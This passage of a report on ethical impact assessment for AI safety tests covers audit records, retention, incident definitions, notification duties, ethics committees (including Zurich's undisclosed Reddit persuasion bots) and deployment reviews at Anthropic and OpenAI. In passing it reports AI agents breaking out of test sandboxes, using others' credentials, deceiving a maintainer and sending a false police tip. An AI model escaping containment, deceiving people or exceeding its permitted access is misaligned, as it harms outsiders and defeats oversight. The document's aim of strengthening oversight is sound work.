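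The network field has two parts, one for the access that was permitted and one for the access that was measured, because the two can differ. In the tests that Irregular built for Anthropic, a field with only the approved policy would have read "none" while the machines were connected to the internet. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions in checklists, since people can tick them without thinking. On this form, "How did you check that the network was closed?" is harder to answer carelessly than "Is the network closed?"

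The entry under deviations describes only what somebody observed. If the team had written "the agent tried to escape", the record would have contained a wrong guess. For the same reason, *Eurasia Review* argues that an agent's explanation of its own conduct can't replace tool logs, network records and the accounts of people it affected. The phrase "cause unknown" should stay in the record even after the team finds the cause, because it shows what the security lead knew when he stopped the test.

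Some of the best evidence may be the records that outside services make when an agent logs in, because the agent usually can't change them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the October practices for leaving out records of the accounts and digital keys that agents use. The writer is an executive at the security company Mitiga and may have a commercial interest in such records, but the criticism is sound, especially because agents used other people's login details in the attack on Hugging Face.

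Software can fill in most of these fields. People need to write only the deviations, warnings and decisions, so an uneventful run takes almost no extra work.

### Why old records matter

Anthropic could find the break-ins by its models only because it still had the transcripts. If the company had deleted transcripts after 60 days, it would have lost the evidence of the April incidents. Even a six-month limit would have erased the evidence of the January incident, which the company found in August.

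Other organisations have learned of incidents late. According to TechRadar, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days. Anyone notified that late needs logs that go back at least as far to check what happened.

A customer who pays for a test has a further problem, because the evaluator may discover a fault in the environment months later while working for someone else. SC Media's commentary proposes that testing contracts should cover this with three terms:

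- The evaluator keeps a dated record of every run, detailed enough to show which configuration it used.
- If the evaluator finds a serious fault in something the customer's runs used, it must tell the customer, even if the fault came to light in another customer's test. The notice should list the affected runs, the control that failed, any outside network activity and the evidence that is still missing.
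- The customer can ask the evaluator to check all its past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

The right to have past runs checked is the most useful of these for a small customer, who may not be as close to the evaluator as a large developer is. It also gives the evaluator a reason to keep good records. But the right can't be exercised once the evaluator has deleted the logs, so the contract also needs a retention period. Two years seems reasonable for transcripts given the delays so far, and the run records are small enough to keep longer. Nobody should delete anything relevant while an investigation is open.

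Transcripts alone may not be enough to investigate an incident. National Law Review reports that the October practices also recommend preserving the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the test environment, as far as the investigation needs them. The team can then replay the incident to see whether its new controls would have caught the agent. Preserving the weights means keeping a hazardous model that the team might otherwise have destroyed, so someone should set a date for deleting it and be responsible for its security until then.

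### Problems with keeping and using records

Transcripts can contain personal data, and privacy law may require a team to delete it. National Law Review advises organisations to work out, before an incident happens, how to reconcile these duties with the need for evidence. One solution is to replace names with codes and delete the key to the codes before deleting anything else. If an agent has copied a stranger's data, the team should ask the owner before destroying the copy, because the owner may need it to find out what the agent took.

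Transcripts with hazardous content, such as a working attack, belong in a restricted archive that the reviewer can read and that logs every access. Other readers should get a redacted copy with a note explaining how much was removed and why.

Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with because the developer controls most of the evidence. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, recommend giving evaluators access only to what they need and only for a limited time. These limits are sensible precautions against theft, but if an evaluator must delete everything when its access ends, nobody outside the developer can check the test later. The developer and evaluator could instead leave an encrypted copy of the records with an independent archive and agree in advance on the reasons for opening it.

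Involving lawyers can also make records less accessible. National Law Review suggests conducting some investigations under a lawyer's direction so that legal privilege keeps the reports confidential. This is understandable for a company that expects a lawsuit, but it could hide the best account of an incident from the people harmed. Organisations should therefore keep the run records and the timeline as ordinary working documents, separate from any legal advice.

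A team may also log selectively, deliberately or by accident. If it records only successful connections, an agent that tried 50 times to reach a forbidden address and failed will appear to have done nothing wrong. If the team discards crashed runs, it may lose the ones in which something unusual happened. Numbering the runs in advance makes gaps visible, and a reviewer can compare the records with the developer's logs. If the developer's computers handled 412 sessions and the evaluator filed 400 records, someone has to explain the missing 12.

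Records are of little use if nobody reads them. Anthropic admits that both it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. At ten minutes each, reading all 141,006 transcripts in its first search would have taken one person about 13 years of full-time work. A random sample of 1,000 would probably have missed all six runs with break-ins. Reviewers can work far more efficiently by searching the network logs for connections that shouldn't exist and then reading the transcripts of those runs. The October practices recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family than the one under investigation cross-check them.

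### What counts as an incident

National Law Review reports that NIST, the NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* as significant action by one or more AI agents that neither the operator nor an attacker directed and that undermines the operator's limits on the task or safeguards for human oversight. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The three agencies also define a near miss as an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

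The operator's limits can be implicit, so the definition seems to cover the British test, in which nobody had told the agents to leave strangers alone. It leaves out cases where an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker, and harms that no agent caused, such as a red-teamer's nightmares or an employee's leak of a working attack. A team should therefore use a broader rule for its own reports and tell the reviewer about anything that harmed an affected party or nearly did. An unexplained lookup of an outside address belongs in such a report until someone finds the cause.

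### Who should learn what

People need different information depending on what they have to do with it. The levels below draw partly on the October practices, but the deadlines are suggestions:

| Who | What they should receive | When | What the team may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | What happened to them, what the agent took or left behind, relevant parts of the transcript, a person to call | Within a day of the team having good reason to think they were affected | Other victims' details |
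| Reviewer | Access to the whole audit trail | The same day for a stop or an incident, otherwise on request | Nothing that bears on the risk |
| Authorities | Reports required by law, and the unsanctioned actions with evidence of their cause | By the legal deadline, or within days if there is none | Personal data they don't need |
| Public | Purpose and size of the test, what went wrong, kinds of people affected, limits of the investigation, changes made | Once affected parties know and any urgent flaw is fixed | Working attacks, names of victims, weaknesses in current defences |

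The team should tell affected parties first, because they may still be able to limit the damage. If an agent has taken a company's credentials, the company can change them that afternoon, but only if somebody tells it. The team shouldn't wait until it understands the whole incident. It can report what it knows, mark the rest as uncertain, and follow up when it learns more.

TechRadar objects that the October practices address only the organisations that run the agents and neglect the victims. This is partly unfair, because the agencies recommend notifying third parties whose systems an agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with their incident responders. But the practices are voluntary, so a victim still depends on the laboratory choosing to notify it. A Senate bill in October 2026 would have required large AI suppliers to the Pentagon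 to report security incidents within 72 hours, The Vanguard USA reported. Other laboratories may already have legal duties, and a team should find out which apply before it starts a test.

The agencies recommend sharing details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. A laboratory could easily decide that it is never appropriate to publish a near miss, since nobody outside would know it had happened. Other laboratories would then lose the chance to check their own tests for the same weakness. *Eurasia Review* suggests a reasonable compromise: regulators and affected operators receive confidential technical reports, and everyone else gets a summary.

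After its incidents, Anthropic similarly promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript. It withheld the others for the time being to protect the affected organisations, and discussed giving METR access to all the transcripts. Protecting a victim is a good reason to remove its name, and the victim should be able to read the public account before publication and ask for its name to be removed. Neither the victim nor the developer should be able to suppress the account, because other people may be exposed to the same fault.

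Early accounts will contain mistakes. On 3 August, Anthropic corrected the name of an evaluation in its July report and dated the correction at the foot of the page. A team should do the same for more serious errors and send the correction to everyone who received the original, because an affected company may have stopped looking for damage after reading that there was none.

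## How the assessment differs from review by a research ethics committee

Universities send research on people to a research ethics committee, which protects the people being studied. Tests of AI systems often have no human participants but can still harm people outside the experiment, so a team may need an ethical impact assessment as well.

### What a committee does

A research ethics committee can approve a proposal, ask for changes or refuse it. In the United States, most duties of an institutional review board come from the Common Rule, a policy that many federal departments share. The text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). According to HHS's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects ('Common Rule')*, the Belmont Report of 1979 strongly influenced the American system. The report set out three principles for research on people: respect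 for persons, beneficence and justice.

A board has at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one is mainly concerned with science, at least one is mainly concerned with nonscientific matters, and at least one has no personal or close family tie to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest in a project can answer the board's questions about it but can't help review it. The board can invite specialists to advise, but they don't vote.

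To approve a study, the board must find that:

- the researchers minimise the risks to subjects, partly through sound research design
- those risks are reasonable given the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge
- the selection of subjects is fair
- the researchers will obtain and document informed consent, unless the board waives this
- where appropriate, the researchers monitor the data for signs of harm and protect subjects' privacy
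- vulnerable subjects, such as children and prisoners, have additional safeguards

Some of the board's powers would also suit the review of AI tests. It can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm to subjects. Researchers can't change an approved study until the board has reviewed the change, except to remove an immediate hazard. The institution's officials can refuse a study that the board approved but can't approve one that it didn't. This is a good precedent for limiting a senior officer's power over AI tests.

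These details are from the 2021 edition. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2026) listed the same sections in June 2026, but readers who need the exact wording should check the current text.

### Who counts as a human subject

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator does at least one of two things:

- obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses them
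- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or samples that identify the person

Intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for research purposes. Interaction includes communication between the investigator and the subject.

The words "about whom" exclude most tests of AI models. When a program puts 5,000 questions to a model, the answers are information about the model, which isn't a living individual and so can't be a human subject, whatever duties people may have towards it. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports that boards such as Stanford University's don't regard research on an algorithm as research on human subjects. A team testing a model therefore has no reason to apply, and the board can't ask whether the model could reach the internet.

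The same is true when outsiders could be badly hurt. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's server during a cyber test and patients lose their appointments. The patients are harmed, but they aren't the team's research subjects because the team wasn't collecting information about them. If the agent copied their records and the team analysed the copies, the second part of the definition could apply, but the board would learn about the patients only after the break-in.

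The definition of a human subject can also exclude people inside the laboratory. A red-teamer who writes abusive prompts may not count as a subject, because her work gives the team information about the model rather than about her. She becomes a subject if the team surveys her about her nightmares. A board might therefore review the survey but not the red-teaming that causes the nightmares.

### What a committee leaves out

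Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board that does review a study "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when weighing risks. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

Under the same paragraph, the importance of the knowledge counts in the study's favour. A board reviewing a study of whether a model helps novices to make a virus therefore counts the value of the findings as a benefit, but doesn't count their possible later misuse as a risk. The board's approval doesn't show that anyone considered misuse.

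Without this exclusion, a few people could block a study of taxation because they disliked what a government might do with the results, and nobody can predict such effects well. These are sensible reasons for the exclusion, but they are much weaker reasons for ignoring a working attack that an experiment itself produces and that could leak within a week. Such a leak may not be a "long-range" effect, but even then, the board weighs risks to subjects, and the victims of a leaked attack usually aren't subjects.

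The Common Rule takes some account of people who aren't research subjects, since it requires institutions to promptly report unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others". But this duty is part of the review system for human subjects research, so it wouldn't normally apply to a test with no human subjects.

### Inside, outside or disputed

A novice uplift study is within the committee's remit because the researchers give people tools, watch what they do and analyse the results. The Common Rule exempts some "benign behavioral interventions", but these must be brief and harmless, and a trial like the eight-week one in biology is neither brief nor obviously harmless. The committee would examine consent, privacy and lab safety. It could also consider whether a dangerous new skill might get a participant into trouble. But the people a participant could later hurt with that skill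 aren't research subjects, so the study also needs an impact assessment that considers the risk to them.

Committees have treated shorter online studies in different ways. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed a topic by text without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A committee at the Oxford Internet Institute and a Research Assurance Board at AISI approved the research. AISI's board and committees at Oxford and MIT approved the similar work in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025).

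MIT's committee declared the studies in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) exempt, although some participants talked to a model that argued for a conspiracy theory. Participants still had decent protection, because the consent form warned that the information might be inaccurate and everyone exposed to the false claims had to complete a corrective debriefing before leaving. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) had no board review at all, on the grounds that it used only questionnaires and involved no intervention. Its participants also gave consent and were debriefed. But if they read text meant to change their minds, the study seems to have involved an intervention as the Common Rule defines it, though the rule may not have applied.

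An automated test with no participants is outside the scope of review by a research ethics committee. Using real emails or medical notes could bring it within scope, because these contain private information about identifiable people. Even then, the US Common Rule exempts some reuse of existing data, including identifiable information that is publicly available.

People disagree about whether a test in which an agent may contact strangers counts as research on human subjects. A board would have to decide whether a message from the agent counts as communication by the investigator, and whether the team is obtaining information about the person who receives it. In the British test of July 2026, the researchers were studying the agents, which suggests that the maintainer whom an agent deceived wasn't a subject. But the maintainer's replies are information about how a person reacts to a deceptive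 AI, and a paper that analysed them would be partly about the maintainer.

The Common Rule nearly covers this case. If a team starts research without human subjects and later proposes to involve them, a board must approve the change first. But this requirement doesn't help when people become involved by accident. If its agent could reach anyone, a prudent team would consult a committee beforehand, and would leave strangers' replies out of its analysis until the committee had ruled on them.

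Using persuasion bots in a public forum falls within the scope of research ethics committee review, because the researchers communicate with people through the bots and then measure the effect. Observing public behaviour is often exempt, but this doesn't qualify because the bots take part in the forum. People dispute whether the researchers may do it without consent.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

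On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to post 1,783 comments there over about four months, without the users' knowledge, and counted the deltas.

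The moderators described the experiment in April 2025 in a post preserved as AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). One language model guessed each user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from old posts, and other models received these guesses along with the post they were to answer. The bots' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

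The university's ethics committee had seen the proposal a year earlier. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the proposal was one of four in a joint application and the only one with AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with Reddit's rules. The researchers didn't tell users until afterwards, and they broke the forum's ban on undisclosed bots. The university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

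The researchers also changed the design. According to the moderators, the committee had authorised values-based arguments, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it. They had earlier cited a provision that let them seek approval for a group of studies before settling the details of each, which made it easier for a design to depart from what the committee had read.

It is unclear who was responsible. The university says the researchers were, because the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards. But according to the moderators, the principal investigator received a formal warning after the university's investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the university's account.

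The researchers argued that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that the bots had done little harm.

The argument about feasibility is partly right, because people who know they are talking to a bot may respond differently. But the participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* all consented to a study without being told whether their partner was an AI. The Zurich team could have done something similar and lost only some realism, since people behave less naturally when they know they are in a study. It could also have asked the moderators, who say they would have refused. A probable refusal doesn't justify not asking, though it is a good reason to look for another forum.

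The moderators objected, pointing out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on anyone. OpenAI's design is safer, but it can't show whether a real user changes her mind after reading a reply.

The question is important, but this experiment may not have been a good way to answer it. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a cantonal ethics commission in Switzerland, called its scientific quality "more than dubious". A delta shows only that a user announced a change of mind that day. The moderators also said that using several models for different tasks made the findings hard to interpret.

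Critics also rejected the claim that the experiment did little harm. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was concerned about the forum, which can't work if members suspect they are arguing with bots. The university thought the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Neither side measured the harm, though the users' anger is some evidence of it.

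An American board applying the Common Rule could have waived consent only if:

- the study involved no more than minimal risk
- it wasn't practicable without the waiver, or without any identifiable information it used
- the waiver wouldn't harm the subjects' rights and welfare
- the subjects would learn more afterwards, where appropriate

Minimal risk means no more risk than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Strangers lie on Reddit every day, but few first profile the person they are lying to and then invent a rape to persuade them. The study would therefore probably have failed this condition, and perhaps the one on rights as well.

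The researchers later apologised. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they decided "of their own accord" not to publish. The committee said it would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments.

The committee had noticed the main problems a year before the scandal, but it could not insist that they be fixed and had no way to find out that the design had changed.

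An ethical impact assessment would have listed the forum itself as an affected party. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the bots' comments, points out that rules based on individual consent may overlook harm to a community. It suggests that future guidelines might require researchers to consult the community and disclose AI authorship, and might ban impersonation in forums meant for deliberation. Consultation seems the most useful, because moderators can refuse on behalf of people the researchers could never ask individually.

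### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford has tried to address the harms that a board leaves out. In 2020 it began an Ethics and Society Review (ESR) of AI projects that apply for money from a large AI institute at the university. Most AI research there doesn't go through the board, but most researchers want grants, so Bernstein and colleagues made the review a condition of funding. It works as follows:

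1. The researchers submit a statement with their grant application. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then explain the principles they will use to reduce the risks and how these affect the design.
2. The institute judges the scientific merit and forwards the projects it would like to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the ratings.
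4. The panel meets to discuss the projects that cause most concern. Its members come from departments such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology.
5. The panel recommends some projects at once and asks the other teams to respond, which can take several rounds.
6. The institute releases the money once the process is complete. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

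The requirement to explain what the team will do about a risk was added later. In early statements, researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Researchers assessing an AI test could easily do the same, so the form should have them list a precaution beside every harm.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its concerns, and three of these 16 went through more than one round. The most common concerns in the seed projects were harm to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse stakeholders, dual use, and who was represented in the data. The panel eventually supported every project.

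These discussions led to commitments of varying strength. One team was developing AI tutors, and the panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers. The team committed to a design that assumes a teacher is in the room. Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. After a meeting, this team promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in its papers. This commitment is much weaker because a company that copies the sensor can ignore the papers.

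Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received answers from 23. Of those who answered, 58 per cent felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, as did 67 per cent of those whom the panel had asked to respond. All were willing to go through the review again. In interviews covering 15 projects, researchers wanted more guidance on how to think about ethical problems.

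These answers are encouraging but are weak evidence that the review prevents harm. Twelve project leaders didn't reply, and if the review influenced none of them, the share of leaders it influenced falls from 58 to about 38 per cent. Nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few said they had applied partly because of the review. The researchers may also have been reluctant to criticise a process that controlled their funding. Since every project passed, the first year doesn't show whether the panel would have refused to approve a popular project.

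The ESR also leaves out some people whom an AI test could harm. It covers the effects a technology may have on society after it leaves the laboratory, and it refers questions about research participants to the board. If an agent attacks a server during a test, the server's owner is neither a participant nor someone affected by later use of the research, so a university could run both reviews well without anyone considering the harm to her.

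### Whether to widen the committees' remit

A simpler solution might be to let existing committees consider more kinds of harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) argues for this, drawing on earlier literature, workshops with 42 people from public and private AI research institutions, and eight interviews. It divides the ethical risks of research into harms from the research process, threats to research integrity, and broader effects on society. Committees traditionally examine only the research process, and usually only once, before the research starts.

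The institute recommends that committees have researchers write about the wider effects of their work. It also recommends that committees review high-risk projects at more than one stage, for instance when the team collects data and again when it publishes, and that they include members from several disciplines and people with experience of the problems at issue.

The main obstacle is limited expertise. The institute found that many committees lack the training and resources to assess AI research, and that members are often unpaid volunteers. A committee used to judging questionnaires couldn't easily tell whether a network is really closed. It could invite a security specialist, but under the Common Rule the specialist couldn't vote, and the voting members would have to trust her on the most important question.

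Approval by an ethics committee doesn't guarantee good judgement about communities either. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that researchers retracted after complaints that it had distressed an online community, although they said they had secured ethical approval. Giving the same committees more to consider won't help unless they also hear from people outside the university.

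Committees are reasonably independent of the project but less independent of the institution, since only one member has to come from outside. The Stanford panel has a similar problem because professors review their colleagues, and it keeps the first round of comments anonymous to protect working relationships. A panel reviewing a dangerous AI test should have several outside members, because one outsider among five can be outvoted even after raising a good question.

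A further objection is that review boards are slow. Bernstein and colleagues describe boards as working to regular deadlines, such as monthly ones, which suits a study that takes a year to plan but not a test of a model that customers are already using. Giving boards a wider remit would lengthen the wait for everyone, including researchers with harmless questionnaires. The Common Rule reduces delay by letting one experienced member approve some low-risk studies. That member can't refuse a study alone, which protects researchers from one person's prejudices. Reviewers of AI tests could do the same for mild cases, with a single reviewer approving tests and referring any doubtful ones to the full panel.

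The hardest problem is that the Common Rule usually doesn't cover private companies that pay for their own tests, even when the tests have participants. The rule applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so changing its definition of risk wouldn't affect companies outside it. State laws may still apply, and some companies have their own committees. Microsoft's research division set one up in 2013 that also considers effects on communities. But the Ada Lovelace Institute found that many corporate committees publish neither their procedures nor their decisions, and bind outside experts with strict confidentiality agreements.

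Bernstein and colleagues suggest, however, that companies could copy the funding condition by making review a condition of some other resource, such as new staff. For an AI developer, the obvious choice is computing time, because a team can't run a large test without it. This would work only if whoever allocates that time doesn't also want the test's result.

It seems better for the research ethics committee to review the effects on participants and for a separate specialist panel to review the effects on other people. The committee knows more about consent, and the panel can learn about containment and misuse without delaying unrelated studies such as surveys. An uplift study should start only if both approve it. Each should read the other's review documents, because otherwise each may assume that the other has considered maintainers, red-teamers or server owners.

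| | Research ethics committee under the Common Rule | Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Ethical impact assessment of an AI experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Human subjects | Society, groups within it, the wider world | Anyone whom the test or its result may affect |
| When it applies | Federally supported or regulated research on people, unless exempt | Applications to a participating grant programme | Every AI safety experiment, with lighter review for mild ones |
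| Outsiders harmed during a test | Usually outside its remit | Not a stated concern | A main concern |
| Misuse of the findings | Excluded if it is a long-range effect | A main concern | Included |
| Wrong results | Considered only as part of sound design | Panel members disagreed on when poor methods are an ethical issue | Included |
| Consent | Required unless exempt or waived | Left mostly to the board | Recorded for each party, with the committee handling participants |
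| Timing | Before the study, then at least yearly for riskier work | Before funding, then yearly | Before the test, during it and whenever the facts change |
| Power | Can refuse or suspend a study | Can recommend against funding | Reviewer can refuse, and someone can halt a run at once |
| Private companies | Usually outside the rule | Outside | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| Standing | Federal regulation | Practice at one university | Proposal drawn from related fields |

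## How the assessment differs from a deployment risk review

A deployment risk review mainly protects the people who will encounter the finished system, so it can overlook people a test puts at risk. A research ethics committee can overlook them too, because it protects the participants in a study.

### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or sabotage by a misaligned model. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks that remain after its precautions.

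The evidence includes tests of what the models can do and how they tend to behave, and an account of how well the safeguards work. This evidence can be limited. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models by February 2026, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models being just as risky, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

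They can release a model, add safeguards or delay. Anthropic's commitment to delay has narrowed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version commits it to delay in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research: when Anthropic has a clear lead, and when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic can't yet match them. It can still choose to pause at other times. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause in general release doesn't by itself stop anyone from testing the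 models.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) assesses how likely severe harm is when people use a model, taking safeguards into account. The assessment depends on two levels of capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. A model with a High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model with a Critical capability also needs them during development.

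OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards. It can recommend deployment, further tests or stronger protection, and the company's leadership decides.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anyone citing the two levels should check whether the new version has replaced them.

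Developers run many dangerous tests because frameworks like these call for them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. A developer can therefore run the kind of test that most needs an ethical impact assessment simply by following its deployment framework.

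### The two reviews compared

The column on tests describes the assessment proposed here, since no standard exists for it.

| | Ethical impact assessment of a test | Deployment risk review |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One experiment and the use of its result | A system in use, or several similar systems |
| Timing | Before the first run and whenever the facts change | Before release, then at intervals |
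| Model configuration | Often no filters, with extra tools or training | Usually filters, monitoring and limits on accounts |
| Exposed people | Participants, staff, outsiders if a barrier fails, anyone a wrong result affects | Users, and anyone they or the model could harm |
| Duration | Hours to months | Often years |
| Reversibility | Staff can halt the runs, but can't undo an escape or a participant's new skill | The developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but can't recall published weights |
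| Decision | Run, change, refuse or stop the test | Release, restrict, delay or withdraw the system |
| Accountable person | The principal investigator for the conduct of the test, the reviewer for its approval | Senior executives |

The configuration matters most, because it can reverse the conclusion. A deployment review may rate a model low-risk because filters block requests for help with weapons. A capability test switches those filters off, so the rating no longer applies to the model the testers are using.

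The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required products for general access to withstand intensive red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, it required a combination of access controls and monitoring instead. This is reasonable, but it means the people around the model depend on controls that a review of the public product may never have examined.

Something similar went wrong on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's August 2026 disclosure that the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons hadn't worked on these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. Outside vendors had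 vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even a fairly unskilled attacker.

Anthropic had a model search the conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk in the real world. The review is fairly reassuring, though it depends on the model having flagged the right conversations.

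The platforms show how a deployment review can miss a configuration, although they weren't running capability tests. Anthropic hadn't considered them as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report. It has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low.

A safe test doesn't show that deployment is safe, because far more people use a deployed model, for longer and in more ways. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 400 runs has about a 0.4 per cent chance of including one such failure. If customers give the model 10 million tasks, they should expect about 100 such failures.

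### A safe test of a model that shouldn't be released

A developer tests a new model's hacking ability with the filters off. The practice machines contain invented records, someone outside the team has confirmed that the machines can't reach the internet, and a monitor can end any run. The panel approves the test, and the test harms nobody. The model breaks into the defended practice network in 30 per cent of its runs.

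The developer plans to release the model with a filter that blocks 98 per cent of requests for help with such attacks. If 10,000 criminals each ask once, 200 get help. If their success rate is the same as in the test, they break into 60 companies. Real networks may be harder or easier to attack, but the deployment reviewer has good reason to refuse.

The true number of break-ins could be far higher, because criminals can rephrase requests that the filter blocks. If each criminal makes 20 attempts and the filter's errors are independent, a third of them will get past it at least once, resulting in about 1,000 break-ins. The developer could release the model only to vetted security teams, or build a filter that recognises repeated attempts. Neither measure would make the original test less acceptable.

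### A releasable model that shouldn't be tested in this way

Suppose a company wants to release a model with strict biology filters. Outside specialists have attacked the filters for two months, using questions whose answers are harmless, and the filters have held. The company assumes that the unfiltered model would give a novice serious help with a pathogen, and it will keep the filters whatever anyone finds. The deployment reviewer is satisfied on that assumption.

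A research team proposes to give 75 novices an unfiltered model and have them try to produce a dangerous virus, to measure how much the model helps. The study would expose staff and neighbours to the virus and might teach some participants a skill they could misuse. The panel should refuse the study because it carries these risks and its result can't change the release decision.

The team might reply that the company could drop its filters if the study found no uplift. The study would then have some value, because filters also block legitimate biologists. The panel would still have to ask whether the team could answer the question well enough using a harmless organism, and it probably could.

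### What the reviews should tell each other

A deployment reviewer usually sees a test through somebody's summary, and the summary can easily lose the details that matter. For the imagined cyber test that the security lead halted at run 301, and the team later finished, a useful note might contain:

- Configuration: research model R, saved copy 7, with the developer's filters off, on 12 practice machines without internet access.
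- Result: no dangerous behaviour in 400 completed runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent.
- Error rates: the test's sensitivity and specificity, or a statement that nobody has measured them.
- Deviations: one unexplained attempt to look up an outside address, later traced to the monitoring software.
- Untested conditions: email and other accounts, tasks lasting more than a day, and tasks with no permitted solution.
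- Expiry: the result applies to copy 7. If the developer trains the model further, the team has to check how much still holds.

The expiry is easy to forget because developers often keep training a model while others are testing it. Without an expiry, the reviewer might approve copy 9 based on evidence about copy 7.

Deviations matter even when the result is good. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The Next Web reports that recent incidents in cyber tests prompted the change. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but wanted the rating to reflect its uncertainty. If the teams had filed the incidents only as security problems, the deployment reviewers would have had less reason to reconsider the rating.

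An outside reviewer depends even more on such notes. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. A reviewer in this position can criticise the report's reasoning but can't discover a deviation that the report leaves out.

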